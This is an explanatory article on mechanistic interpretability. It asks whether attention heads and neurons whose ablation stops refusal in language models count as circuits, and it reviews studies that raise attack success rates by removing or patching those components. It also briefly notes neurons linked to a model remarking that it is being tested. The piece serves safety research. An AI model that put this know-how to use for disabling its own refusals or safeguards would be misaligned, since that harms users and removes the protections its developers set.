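# Why an attention head or neuron whose removal breaks refusal is not yet a circuit

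## What counts as a circuit in a language model?

A circuit is a group of a neural network's internal parts, and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers look for circuits as part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Much of this work now concerns language models, which write text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

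A model refuses when it declines a request, usually one its developers trained it to treat as harmful. A model trained only to continue text will mostly continue it, whatever the request. Developers therefore train it further, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, until it declines harmful requests. This further training adjusts a very large number of values inside the network, with no record of which ones now matter for refusal.

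Several groups have reported attention heads and small sets of neurons ("safety heads" and "safety neurons") whose removal makes a model stop refusing. Researchers use the word "circuit" in a loose sense and a strict one, and whether these findings count as circuits depends on which sense is meant.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token of the text. At first the vector encodes little more than the token itself. It then passes through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Each head and MLP block computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them. The running vector at each token is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last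 token into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. If one leaves aside some rescaling steps, its value after the last layer is a plain sum:

final vector = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP blocks

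Much of the experimental work on circuits depends on that sum. Each component contributes a separate term, so a researcher can delete or swap one term and let the rest of the model run. Information stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, so a component can affect others many layers later. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a standard test case, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) counts roughly 32,000 possible connections even in this small model.

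An attention head moves information from one token's residual stream to another's, and its work divides into two parts. The query-key part determines where the head looks. The head computes a query from the vector at the current token i, and a key from the vector at each token j up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight Aᵢⱼ that token j receives, and the weights add up to one. Researchers say that the head "attends to" the tokens with large weights. The value-output part determines what the head writes. One matrix, V, extracts some information from the vector xⱼ at each token, and a second matrix, O, puts that information into the form in which the head adds it to the stream:

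output at token i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · O V xⱼ

Elhage and colleagues stressed that where a head attends is separable from what it writes. Once a head attends to a token, what it writes depends only on that token, not on why the head attended there. A picture of a head's attention therefore explains, at best, half of what the head does. This arrangement also lets earlier components influence a head in three ways, by altering its queries, its keys or its values.

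An MLP block consists of neurons, typically thousands of them, and works on each token separately. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to get its activation. It then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) concludes that a safety neuron can only transform safety information already in the stream at its own position, because it cannot compare tokens. That seems right for anything that depends on several words together, though a neuron could still respond to a single harmful word at that word's position. Neurons are also hard to describe with a simple label. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

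### Ablation, patching and importance scores

Ablating a component means removing its contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its output on another input. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) switched from zeros to averages because zeros gave noisy results. That may be because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. Replacing an output with its average over a set of texts removes whatever varies across those texts and keeps whatever they share, so the choice of texts determines what the ablation removes.

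Patching means running the model on one input while giving some component the value it had on another input, or in another model. In the usual form, called an interchange test, the researcher prepares two matched prompts, such as a harmful request and a harmless one in nearly the same words, and swaps one component's output between the two runs to see whether that component carries the difference. The swap can go in either direction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the common reading, in which a component is necessary if its value from the altered prompt spoils performance on the original one, and sufficient if its value from the original prompt restores performance on the altered one. Sufficiency is a harder test for a set of components. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require the set to reproduce the behaviour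 while everything outside it runs on values from the altered prompt.

An importance score is a number that ranks components by how much a behaviour or an internal state changes when researchers alter them. In the form that Barez and colleagues give for patching, it is a difference between two runs:

importance of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

Here S is a component or a set of components, and M is any number that measures the behaviour. For a question with one right answer, M might be the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's. For refusal, it might be the share of harmful requests that the model declines. An exact score requires an extra run of the model for each component, which is practical for heads but not for neurons, because there are too many of them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons in each of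 the fairly small models they studied. They used a common shortcut that estimates all the scores together. It multiplies the difference between a component's outputs on the two prompts by the gradient, the rate at which M changes as the component's output changes.

Exact or estimated, the result is one number per component. Two heads can have the same score and do entirely different things.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

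Wang and colleagues produced what is probably the best-known circuit in a language model. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". They generated many such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. On average, the logit of the correct name was 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

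A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any name that appears twice, and giving the one left over. The attention heads of GPT-2 small do something close to this.

The process begins at the second "John", where duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the stream. A parallel route takes two steps. Previous token heads write into the stream at "went" that the token before it was "John". Induction heads at the second "John" then match that information and attend to "went". Their output also indicates where the first "John" is and that the name has occurred before.

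The stream at the second "John" now records that this name is a repeat, but the model makes its prediction at the final "to". S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend from "to" to the second "John" and write a signal that alters the queries of the next class, the name mover heads. Name mover heads attend from "to" to the names earlier in the sentence and copy whichever name they attend to into the output. The signal lowers their attention to "John" in both places, so most of their remaining attention falls on "Mary", and they copy that name.

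The last two classes are negative name mover heads and backup name mover heads. Negative name mover heads make the model less likely to output the name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues guess may hedge against high-loss errors. Backup name mover heads copy the name only when the regular name movers are disabled.

The team tested most parts of this account. To check that name movers copy names, they passed the residual stream at each name through only a head's value-output part and looked at which tokens came out. The original name was among the top five more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To check the connections, they used path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another and leaves its other effects unchanged. When they patched only the path from the four S-inhibition heads to the name movers'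 queries, the name movers' attention shifted back towards the first "John".

They also worked out what information one of the connections carries. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the repeated name's first occurrence seemed to be elsewhere. This reduced the right name's lead by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Using outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same places reduced it by less than 8% as much. So these heads pass on where the first "John" is, but very little about which name it is. An importance score could have ranked every head in this chain near the top without revealing any of this.

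The finished circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. The paper gives its size as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, which is a smaller share because each head in the circuit matters at only a few positions. The team then measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that a proposed circuit reproduces when everything outside it is ablated. They ablated every pair of head and position outside the circuit, and the right name's lead fell by 0.46, to 87% of its original size. However, they left the MLP blocks on throughout. In a separate check, ablating all the MLP blocks after the first layer left the model unable to do the task, so these blocks contribute something that the account leaves out.

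The team also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". If the circuit were complete, removing any subset of its heads should hurt the circuit and the full model about equally, but a search found subsets for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly all of the original lead. Still, the account correctly predicted that repeating both names would confuse the model, since it holds that the model finds the answer by detecting repetition. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

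### A loose use and a strict one

The same paper formally defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model (some of its components and the connections among them) that is responsible for a behaviour. The definition does not require the names, functions and routes that fill the rest of the paper, and later papers differ on whether a circuit must include them.

In the loose use, a circuit is any sparse subgraph that is causally responsible for a behaviour. Li and Subramani define it this way, and so does Khadka. The usual method, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), is to score every connection and keep the smallest set of top-ranked ones that reaches a chosen faithfulness, generally 80% or more. Khadka says his method automates the search but leaves out the interpretation of what each component computes. The connections are not always selected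 individually either. Li and Subramani select components by score and keep whatever connections the model already has between them. Other methods learn a mask, an on-off switch for each component. *S^3martCirc* (2026) notes that most of these methods model which components matter but not how they contribute. Safety research also uses the term loosely. *SafeEvo* (2026) uses such a mask to pick out a set of MLP neurons and calls them a "refusal circuit". "Subnetwork" would be a more exact word for a set of components that researchers keep or remove together without stating what each one does.

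The strict use also requires a role for each component, edges between components, and tests of both. A role specifies what the component reads, what it does with it and what it writes. An edge is a connection through which one component's output changes what a later one does. This use goes back to Olah and colleagues, who studied a network that classifies images. Their circuits consist of features, which are neurons or combinations of neurons with an identifiable meaning, and the weights that connect them. One circuit detects cars by combining windows at the top of a region with wheels at the bottom. For another, which detects curves, they worked out the method from the weights and checked that later features for circles and other round shapes used the curve detectors as expected. They then built a detector from scratch by setting all the weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original.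 They argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing its weights. Their glossary also defines a circuit as just a subgraph, so the strict use comes from the standard of explanation they held themselves to, not from their definition.

Elhage and colleagues applied that standard to language models. They contrasted their aim, an "end-to-end mechanistic account", with earlier work that described attention patterns. In two-layer transformers with no MLP blocks, they found induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what followed the current token last time. These heads depend entirely on a previous token head in the layer below, which copies each token's information one place forward whether or not the sequence repeats. Removing that earlier head should stop the model from continuing repeated sequences in this way, so a researcher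 who had only the removal result might well mislabel it a "repetition head".

A head or neuron whose removal breaks refusal is not yet a circuit in the strict sense. In the loose sense, a small set of safety neurons with a large enough effect on refusal could qualify. Barez and colleagues side with the strict sense on this point. In their framework for evaluating such work, a circuit made of heads and MLP blocks should come with a tested explanation of each node's role.

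The distinction matters because the evidence suggests that a subgraph that passes the loose test does not reliably point to one mechanism. Li and Subramani compared the sets of components selected by two scoring methods, measuring overlap as the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either. For the same task, the two methods' sets of heads and MLP blocks overlapped by only 0.23 on average. Sets that one of the methods selected for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A loose circuit can therefore reflect the scoring method at least as much as the behaviour.

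*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports several subgraphs that perform the indirect-object task but overlap little, one of them with just three connections. Those three seemed indispensable when the test sentences mixed both orders of the two names, but when the researchers took each order separately, they found other sparse subgraphs that performed the task without any of the three. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained small models from scratch on a symbolic version of the task and found that a single layer with two heads could solve it. Heads in the same layer cannot feed one another, so that model cannot be using the relay from duplicate token heads to name movers found in GPT-2 small.

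## What did the studies of safety heads and safety neurons find?

Most studies of refusal inside language models follow the same steps. Researchers score every head or neuron, alter the ones with the highest scores, and check whether the model refuses more or less often. The studies differ in how they compute the score, whether they ablate or patch the components, and how they decide that a model has refused. These choices affect how much the results reveal about mechanism.

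### Heads that can trigger a refusal

In 2023 a small group of researchers ran interchange tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model that Meta had released that year. They wrote 32 requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", half ending in a harmful object such as a bomb and half in a harmless one such as a pie. The rest of the wording never changed, so any difference in the model's response had to come from the object. To measure refusal, they compared how strongly the model favoured two possible first words:

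refusal score = logit of "Sorry" − logit of "Sure"

They then patched values from the harmful requests into runs on the harmless ones. Patching the residual stream at a single token after the object was enough to make the model refuse to explain how to make a pie. The model still treated the request as being about a pie, and one reply included the objection that pies might promote unhealthy eating. The residual stream at that token seems to have carried a signal that the request was harmful, separate from information about what was requested.

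Most of this signal came from attention heads. When the researchers patched only the six heads with the largest effects, the model gave a weak refusal, which became explicit when they doubled the heads' contributions. The outputs of all six heads shifted in roughly the same direction between harmless and harmful requests. Adding the average shift to the residual stream also made the model refuse harmless requests.

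After two attempts to suppress the six heads, the model still firmly refused harmful requests. The heads were therefore sufficient to start a refusal but not necessary for one, and the model must have had other routes to refusal.

The researchers guessed that the model first computes whether a task is harmful, and that later layers combine the result with the task itself to produce the answer. They said they had not yet found the refusal circuit. They had tested only one sentence pattern and one kind of harm, and had not traced which later components use the heads' signal.

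### Heads whose removal stops refusal

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, looked for heads that refusal depends on. They studied Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, two 2023 chat models built on the same base model.

They mainly ablated a head in an unusual way, by flattening its attention so that it attended equally to every token up to the current one. The head still writes to the residual stream, but it writes an average over all those tokens instead of picking out a few, as it normally would. They also tried shrinking the head's output, which had less effect.

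To rank the heads, they defined the Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships. It compares the model's output distribution (the probability it gives to each possible next token) with and without the head, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

Ships(request, head) = KL(P ‖ P′) = Σₜ P(t) · log [P(t) / P′(t)]

P is the distribution before ablation, P′ is the distribution after ablation, and the sum is over all tokens t. The score is zero if ablation leaves the distribution unchanged, and is larger the more the two distributions differ.

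This formula contains no term for refusal. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model with safety training refuses nearly all harmful requests in much the same way, so any departure from its usual distribution suggests a shift towards answering. That will often be true, but the score measures only the size of the change, not its kind. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model starts its reply with "I", as in "I cannot", 90% of the time, with "Sorry" 5% of the time and with "Sure" 5% of the time. Ablating one head swaps the probabilities of "I" and "Sorry", and ablating another swaps those of "I" and "Sure". Both heads score 2.46, but the model complies only when the second is ablated.

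For that reason, the model's answers are more informative. The team ablated the highest-scoring head, let the model write up to 128 tokens in reply to each request, and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. Papers use this term even when, as here, nobody is attacking the model. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the ASR rose from 0.04 to 0.64 for Llama and from 0.27 to 0.55 for Vicuna. A single head makes up about 0.006% of Llama's parameters.

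This experiment picked the highest-scoring head separately for each request, so the head could differ between requests. However, the team also ablated each of Llama's 1,024 heads in turn and measured the ASR each time. Most ablations had a negligible effect, and the few heads that mattered were the same for both sets of requests. This sweep is better evidence than the Ships ranking because it measures what the model does and doesn't assume that any change is a change towards answering.

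The team judged answers with a list of about 40 words and phrases, including "sorry", "illegal" and "However". They counted an answer as safe if it contained any of these or was very short or repetitive, and as harmful otherwise. Keyword matching can err in both directions. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026), a study of single MLP neurons in newer models, rejects it as unreliable because a model can apologise and then give a harmful answer, or refuse without any of the usual phrases.

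The other feature is the prompt format. The headline figures come from a plain question-and-answer layout, which the team chose so that both models would get the same input. In Llama's official chat format, the unaltered model gave no harmful answers, and ablation raised the ASR to a little over 0.3. That effect is still large, but it appears to be about half the size of the headline effect.

### Scoring heads over a whole set of requests

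A head that ranks first for one request may not rank first for the next, so Zhou and colleagues also defined a version of Ships for a whole set of requests. It compares the model's internal states rather than its output. They run the model on every harmful request, record the top-layer activations, and stack them into a table with one row per request. They then use singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into its main patterns, to get a series of columns with one entry per request. The leading columns describe the main ways the requests resemble or differ from one another inside the model.

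They repeat this with a head ablated and measure how far the leading columns have turned:

Ships(set of requests, head) = φ₁ + φ₂ + ... + φᵣ

Each φ is a principal angle between the space spanned by the first r columns in the normal model and the space they span after the ablation. An angle of zero means a pattern is intact, and an angle of 90 degrees means it is gone.

This score measures refusal even less directly than the original one. It treats the main patterns in the top-layer activations as the ones that matter for safety. But harmful requests also differ in topic, length and wording, and a head that carries any of this information to the top layer could score highly. Still, the score did find heads that matter. Removing the head it ranked first for Llama raised the ASR by 0.63 on one set of requests and by 0.58 on another, almost as much as when the team chose a head for each request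 separately. For Vicuna, the rises were only 0.13 and 0.24.

To find groups of heads, the team used a greedy search called Sahara (Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm). It starts with an empty group. In each round, it tries adding each head in the model separately, computes the dataset score for each enlarged group, and keeps the head that produces the highest score. The search stops when the group reaches a chosen size, typically no more than five heads. Because it doesn't generate full answers, it took about 6 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), compared with an estimated 850 hours for methods that do.

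Ablating groups of heads raised ASR only slightly more than ablating single heads. The largest rise for Llama was 0.72, compared with 0.63 for one head on the same requests. Beyond a certain size, ablating larger groups raised ASR less, because the damaged model began to write nonsense, which the team counted as harmless. Zhou and colleagues describe the heads in a group as working together to detect and reject harmful requests, but the search doesn't test that. It shows that ablating the heads together changes the top-layer activations a great deal, which would also happen if each head did an unrelated job and none affected another.

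They also conclude that these heads act mainly as "feature extractors for safety", which pick out the information in a request that the model needs to refuse. Their main evidence is the comparison between flattening a head's attention and shrinking its output. Ablating the safety heads also only slightly reduced Llama's performance on five general tests of reading, reasoning and common sense, so they argue that the heads are primarily responsible for safety.

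The general tests make it unlikely that the ablation simply broke the model, but they don't show what the head extracts. The results would fit a head that responds to harmful content. They would also fit a head that gathers a summary of the whole request, if refusal depends on that summary more than performance on the five tests does.

The ten highest-scoring heads in Llama and Vicuna also overlapped substantially. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads acquired much of their importance before safety training, in the base model the two share. That is plausible, but it fits general-purpose heads at least as well as heads that specialise in safety.

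### Heads whose removal increases refusal

Some heads appear to work against refusal. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Several of these models often comply with harmful requests, and the paper examined whether they fail to detect the harm or detect it and comply anyway.

Yin and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal state how likely the model is to refuse. In the models with poor safety records, this estimate rose as the model thought about a harmful request, then plateaued at about the same level as in safer models. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They call this drop a "refusal cliff" and infer that the models recognise the harm but something then suppresses the refusal.

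The probe may not measure refusal alone. Its refusal examples came from a set of harmful requests and its non-refusal examples from ordinary conversations, so it could have learned partly to recognise harmful subject matter. Part of the drop might then mean only that the final tokens hold less information about the subject.

To find the source of the drop, the team took each head's output at that point, treated it as though it were the only thing in the residual stream, and passed it to the probe:

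score of head = w · (what the head writes) + b

Here w and b are the numbers the probe learned in training. A low score means the head writes against refusal, as the probe measures it. Unlike Ships, the calculation doesn't alter the model. It covers only what a head writes directly, so an early head that influenced refusal by changing the input to a later one could score near zero. A few heads, mostly in the deeper layers, had strongly negative scores, and the team named them refusal suppression heads.

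They then set the outputs of these heads to zero. Ablating about 3% of heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Without ablation, two of the models gave harmful answers to 31% and 32% of a standard set of direct requests. This time a separate safety classifier judged the answers, which is better than checking them against a list of phrases.

Of the head studies described here, this one comes closest to describing what its heads write, which is one part of their role, but it explains less about what they read. Yin and colleagues suppose that the heads attend to something earlier in the text that triggers the switch. The heads might also have a more general function, such as moving the model from thinking to answering. Removing such heads could well make refusals more common, even if the heads had nothing to do with harm.

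The researchers write that some readers may remain unconvinced by their conclusions, "and rightly so", because activations mix signals for several tasks and other components can partly make up for an ablation. They also say that they left MLP blocks and the interactions between layers largely unexplored.

### Neurons that carry safety training into another model

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MLP neurons without removing any. They compared the same model before and after safety training to identify which neurons account for the difference.

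They started with three base models, Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7b-v0.1 and Gemma-7b. They trained each one first to hold a conversation and then to prefer harmless answers. Both stages used a method that only multiplies each neuron's activation by an adjustable factor. The vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream keeps its direction, so the same neuron can be compared before and after the harmlessness training.

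Each neuron gets a change score. The team takes text that the earlier version has written, feeds it to both versions, and records the neuron's activation at every token of the reply:

change score = √ [ average over tokens of (activation before safety training − activation after)² ]

Few neurons changed much. In Llama, only 876 of roughly 350,000 neurons had a change score above 0.1. Like Ships, this score measures change of any kind, so a neuron could score highly because safety training gave it a new function, because it responds to changes in earlier layers, or because the safer model's output has a different tone.

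The team then tested whether the high-scoring neurons affect behaviour. They ran both versions on the same text. For each new token, they copied the chosen neurons' activations from the safety-trained version into the earlier one, generated the token with the earlier one and added it to the text, until the answer was complete. Another model, trained on human judgements of harm, then scored the answers, with lower scores for safer ones. These scores measure safety, which is not quite the same as refusal, because a model can also give a harmless answer without refusing.

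Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons (5.7% of the neurons in Llama, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma) closed most of the gap. On one standard set of test questions, Llama scored −2.4 before safety training, −11.8 after it and −12.0 with the copied activations. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons from each layer had no effect, and the effect of copying sets of 20,000 neurons fell quickly further down the ranking. When the team repeated the training five times with different random seeds, more than 95% of the selected neurons were the same. Copying barely affected how well the models predicted ordinary text.

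Chen and colleagues summarise their result as restoring over 90% of safety performance with about 5% of neurons. A later version of the paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2025), gives the same figures.

The 90% figure depends on how recovery is measured. On the same questions, Gemma scored −8.2 before safety training, −12.6 with the copied activations and −13.6 after full training. The patched score is 93% of the fully trained one, but because Gemma was already fairly safe before training, the patch closed only 81% of the gap between the scores before and after training. Across the team's four sets of test questions, the 2024 figures imply that patching closed between about two thirds of the gap and slightly more than all of it. When the team patched the original base models, which had never learned to hold a conversation, patching usually closed around two thirds of the gap.

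These effects are large even at the lower end, and the random control shows that the choice of neurons matters. The experiment shows that these activations are enough to make a less safe model behave more safely when a safer model supplies them. Unlike an ablation, it doesn't test whether the safer model would stop refusing without them.

It also leaves open where the decision to refuse takes place. When the safety-trained version processes a harmful request, its later neurons may only pass on a result computed by earlier components. Copying those neurons would transfer the result but not the computation behind it. A set of 20,000 neurons could easily contain both the origin of the difference and many of its consequences, and the change score can't separate them. In their limitations, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they found which neurons affect safety but not how.

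### Safety neurons under other definitions

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, use the term "safety neuron" differently from Chen and colleagues. Their "neuron" is a single row or column of a weight matrix, including the matrices inside attention heads, and they identify safety neurons by the effect of removing them. The safety neurons they found contain under 1% of a model's parameters and are mostly in the attention heads. Chen and colleagues looked only at MLP neurons, so they could not have found most of these.

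Zhao and colleagues also trained the safety neurons alone, which lowered the harmfulness score of a Llama-3-8B chat model from 65.5 to 2.0. This result is useful for making a model safer without training the rest of it. It is weaker evidence of what the neurons did before training, since training can give a component a new function as well as strengthen its old one.

*SafeNeuron* (2026) describes a way of training models to build redundant safety representations, so that removing particular neurons does less damage. How much a model relies on a few neurons must therefore depend partly on how its developers trained it.

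Neurons selected for their effect on another behaviour can also affect refusal. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) concerns neurons in the reasoning model QwQ-32B that influence whether it says that someone is probably testing it. The researchers altered 30,000 of these neurons and looked at questions where the model made no such remark with or without the alteration. Its refusal rate still fell from 0.565 to 0.464, compared with 0.545 when they altered matched random neurons. They conclude that the same neurons support both behaviours. Someone ranking neurons by their effect on refusal might have found some of these and called them safety neurons.

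### The main studies side by side

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small, old models. Llama 2, Vicuna 1.5 and Mistral 7B date from 2023, and Gemma 7B from early 2024. The two reasoning models with the 31% and 32% rates, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, date from January 2025. Larger and newer models may not depend on so few components.

The table sets out what each of the main studies altered, measured and claimed, and which parts of a circuit it left unstated.

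| Study | Altered | Measured | Claimed | Role and edges left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 patching experiments (Llama 2) | Six heads, given their values from a harmful request | "Sorry" logit minus "Sure" logit, and the replies | The heads can induce refusal of harmless requests | What the heads detect in the request; which later components read their signal |
| Zhou and colleagues (Llama 2, Vicuna) | One head or a small group, mainly by flattening its attention | Change in output or top-layer activations; ASR by a list of phrases | The heads extract features that safety depends on | Which features they extract; what feeds the heads; whether heads in a group affect one another |
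| Yin and colleagues (reasoning models) | About 3% of heads, set to zero | Probe's estimate of refusal; ASR by a safety classifier | The heads suppress a refusal that the model had been going to make | What triggers the heads; how later layers use what they write |
| Chen and colleagues (Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma) | About 20,000 MLP neurons, given their values from a safety-trained model | Change in activation; safety rating of the answers | A small share of neurons accounts for most of the effect of safety training | What any neuron computes; which neurons start the change and which pass it on |

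## What follows when removing a component stops refusal?

It is tempting to read a removal result as the discovery of where refusal happens. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Removing component X stops the model from refusing harmful requests.
2. So X contributes causally to refusal, under the conditions of the test.
3. So X implements refusal.

Line 2 follows from line 1, as long as the researchers removed what they meant to remove. But line 3 doesn't follow from line 2, because to implement refusal, X would have to carry out the computation that turns a harmful request into a refusal. That computation can depend on X even if X doesn't carry it out.

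### From removal to causal contribution

A controlled comparison supports line 2. Researchers can run a model twice on the same request, changing only X's output between runs. If the model refuses in one run and complies in the other, the change to X must be responsible, because the runs initially differed in no other way.

A removal result applies to one model, one set of requests, one prompt format, one way of judging answers and one replacement for X's output. Li and Subramani point out that zero, a common replacement, is an arbitrary value, with no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component. If X never outputs zero in normal use, zeroing it could stop refusal either by removing the information X carried or by giving later components an input they never received in training.

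Researchers can also fail to remove X at all. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes this mistake in existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. In that model, the outputs of a layer's 12 heads are placed side by side, and a matrix then mixes them into the vector that is added to the residual stream. Ablating a head requires blanking its part before the mixing. The faulty code blanked a slice of the result after the mixing, so it removed a little of every head's contribution instead of one head's entire contribution.

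Huang compared the faulty and correct versions on a copying task, in which the model sees four random words, then the first three again, and has to predict the fourth. The two versions' scores for the model's 144 heads were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

When done correctly, the ablations gave good evidence that the heads contributed causally. Huang used half of the examples to pick the five heads with the largest effects, then tested those heads on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, cutting its probability by about a third. The average for randomly chosen heads was 0.03, and none of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an effect.

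Even so, Huang does not claim that these heads compute the copying. Huang ranks claims about a component from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (a researcher can read some piece of information off the component), intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. Huang classes the GPT-2 result as the third, an intervention effect. To count as a specific contribution, the heads would have to matter more for copying than for other tasks. A comparison with simple addition gave only weak evidence of this (p = 0.078), and a larger rerun gave weaker evidence (p = 0.274). A claim about mechanistic role would need further kinds of experiment, such as patching and tests of how the heads respond to different inputs.

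The list of heads shows that the effect of removing a head doesn't necessarily reveal its role. Induction heads do this sort of copying, and they depend on a head in an earlier layer. Three of Huang's five heads are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads, whatever else they contribute.

### From causal contribution to role

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat causal relevance and causal role as findings that need separate evidence. An ablation or a patch can show that a component matters to a behaviour, but the same effect may fit several accounts of what the component does. Hu and colleagues borrow an example from research on zebra finches. When researchers suddenly silence one region of a finch's brain, the bird immediately stops singing properly. When they destroy the region permanently, the bird's song suffers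 for a while and then recovers. If the region were indispensable for song, destroying it should impair singing at least as much as silencing it temporarily. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the shock that sudden silencing gives to downstream circuits.

The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes ablation as a way to measure the causal importance of components, rather than the causal relationships between them.

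At least five roles could explain why removing a safety head or safety neuron stops refusal. For example, the component might be a harm detector, which combines information about the request into a signal that the request is harmful. It might be a relay, which passes on a signal that an earlier component computed, for instance by moving it from the word "bomb" to the last token, where the model begins its reply. Or it might be a constant contributor, which adds the same amount to the residual stream for every request, and without which the total never reaches the level at which the model refuses.

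The other two roles have even less to do with harm. Developers usually train models to refuse within a chat format, where special markers show which text comes from the user. X might respond to those markers, in which case removing it would stop the model from treating the text as a request to an assistant. Or X might carry general information, such as the request's topic, that the model uses for refusal and many other tasks.

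A removal result alone doesn't favour any of these possibilities. Zhou and colleagues increased harmful answers by ablating a single head, and that result is compatible with all five. Even the harm detector would not implement refusal by itself, because something else in the model would still have to turn its signal into the words of a refusal.

### Three mechanisms with the same removal result

Some invented numbers make the problem concrete. Suppose that a model has two components, X and Y, and refuses whenever the total that reaches its final step is at or above a threshold. Here are three ways to build it:

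- **Mechanism A:** X writes 3 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, and the model refuses at a total of 2. Y has no connection to refusal.
- **Mechanism B:** X always writes 1. Y writes 2 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, and the model refuses at a total of 3.
- **Mechanism C:** Y writes 3 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. X copies Y, the final step reads only X, and the model refuses at a total of 2.

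X detects harm in model A, contributes a constant amount in model B and relays a signal in model C. All three models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so nobody could tell them apart by their normal behaviour. The table shows each model's total on a harmful request, and what the model then does, when a researcher changes X or Y.

| Mechanism | No change | X set to zero | X set to its average | Y given its harmless value |
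|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (refuses at 2) | 3: refuses | 0: answers | 1.5: answers | 3: refuses |
| B (refuses at 3) | 1 + 2 = 3: refuses | 0 + 2 = 2: answers | 1 + 2 = 3: refuses | 1 + 0 = 1: answers |
| C (refuses at 2) | 3: refuses | 0: answers | 1.5: answers | 0: answers |

Setting X to zero stops refusal in A, B and C. If we measure importance by the drop in the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, X gets the highest possible score in all three. The drop in the total is a slightly better measure because it is 3 in A and C but only 1 in B. However, it can't distinguish A from C, and a drop of 1 could just as well come from a weak harm detector.

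Replacing X with its average does distinguish B from A and C. When half the requests are harmful, X averages 1.5 in A and C, and 1 in B. X always has its average value in B, so the replacement changes nothing and the model still refuses. In A and C, the average falls short of the threshold and refusal stops. Refusal in those models depends on X's output varying from one request to another, whereas in B it depends only on X being present. The model in B can't refuse without X, but X only lowers the amount that Y must supply from 3 to 2, and it would be odd to describe that as recognising harm or deciding to refuse.

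This test's result also depends on which requests go into the average. If two thirds or more of them were harmful, X would average at least 2 in A and C, and all three models would keep refusing. A researcher who averaged over only harmful requests could wrongly conclude that X was a constant contributor in all three.

Separating A from C requires changing something other than X. Setting Y to its value on a harmless request makes no difference in A, where Y is not connected. In C, X copies the new value, the total falls to 0, and the model answers. The model also answers in B, because Y detects the harm there too, so telling all three apart requires both this test and the averaging test.

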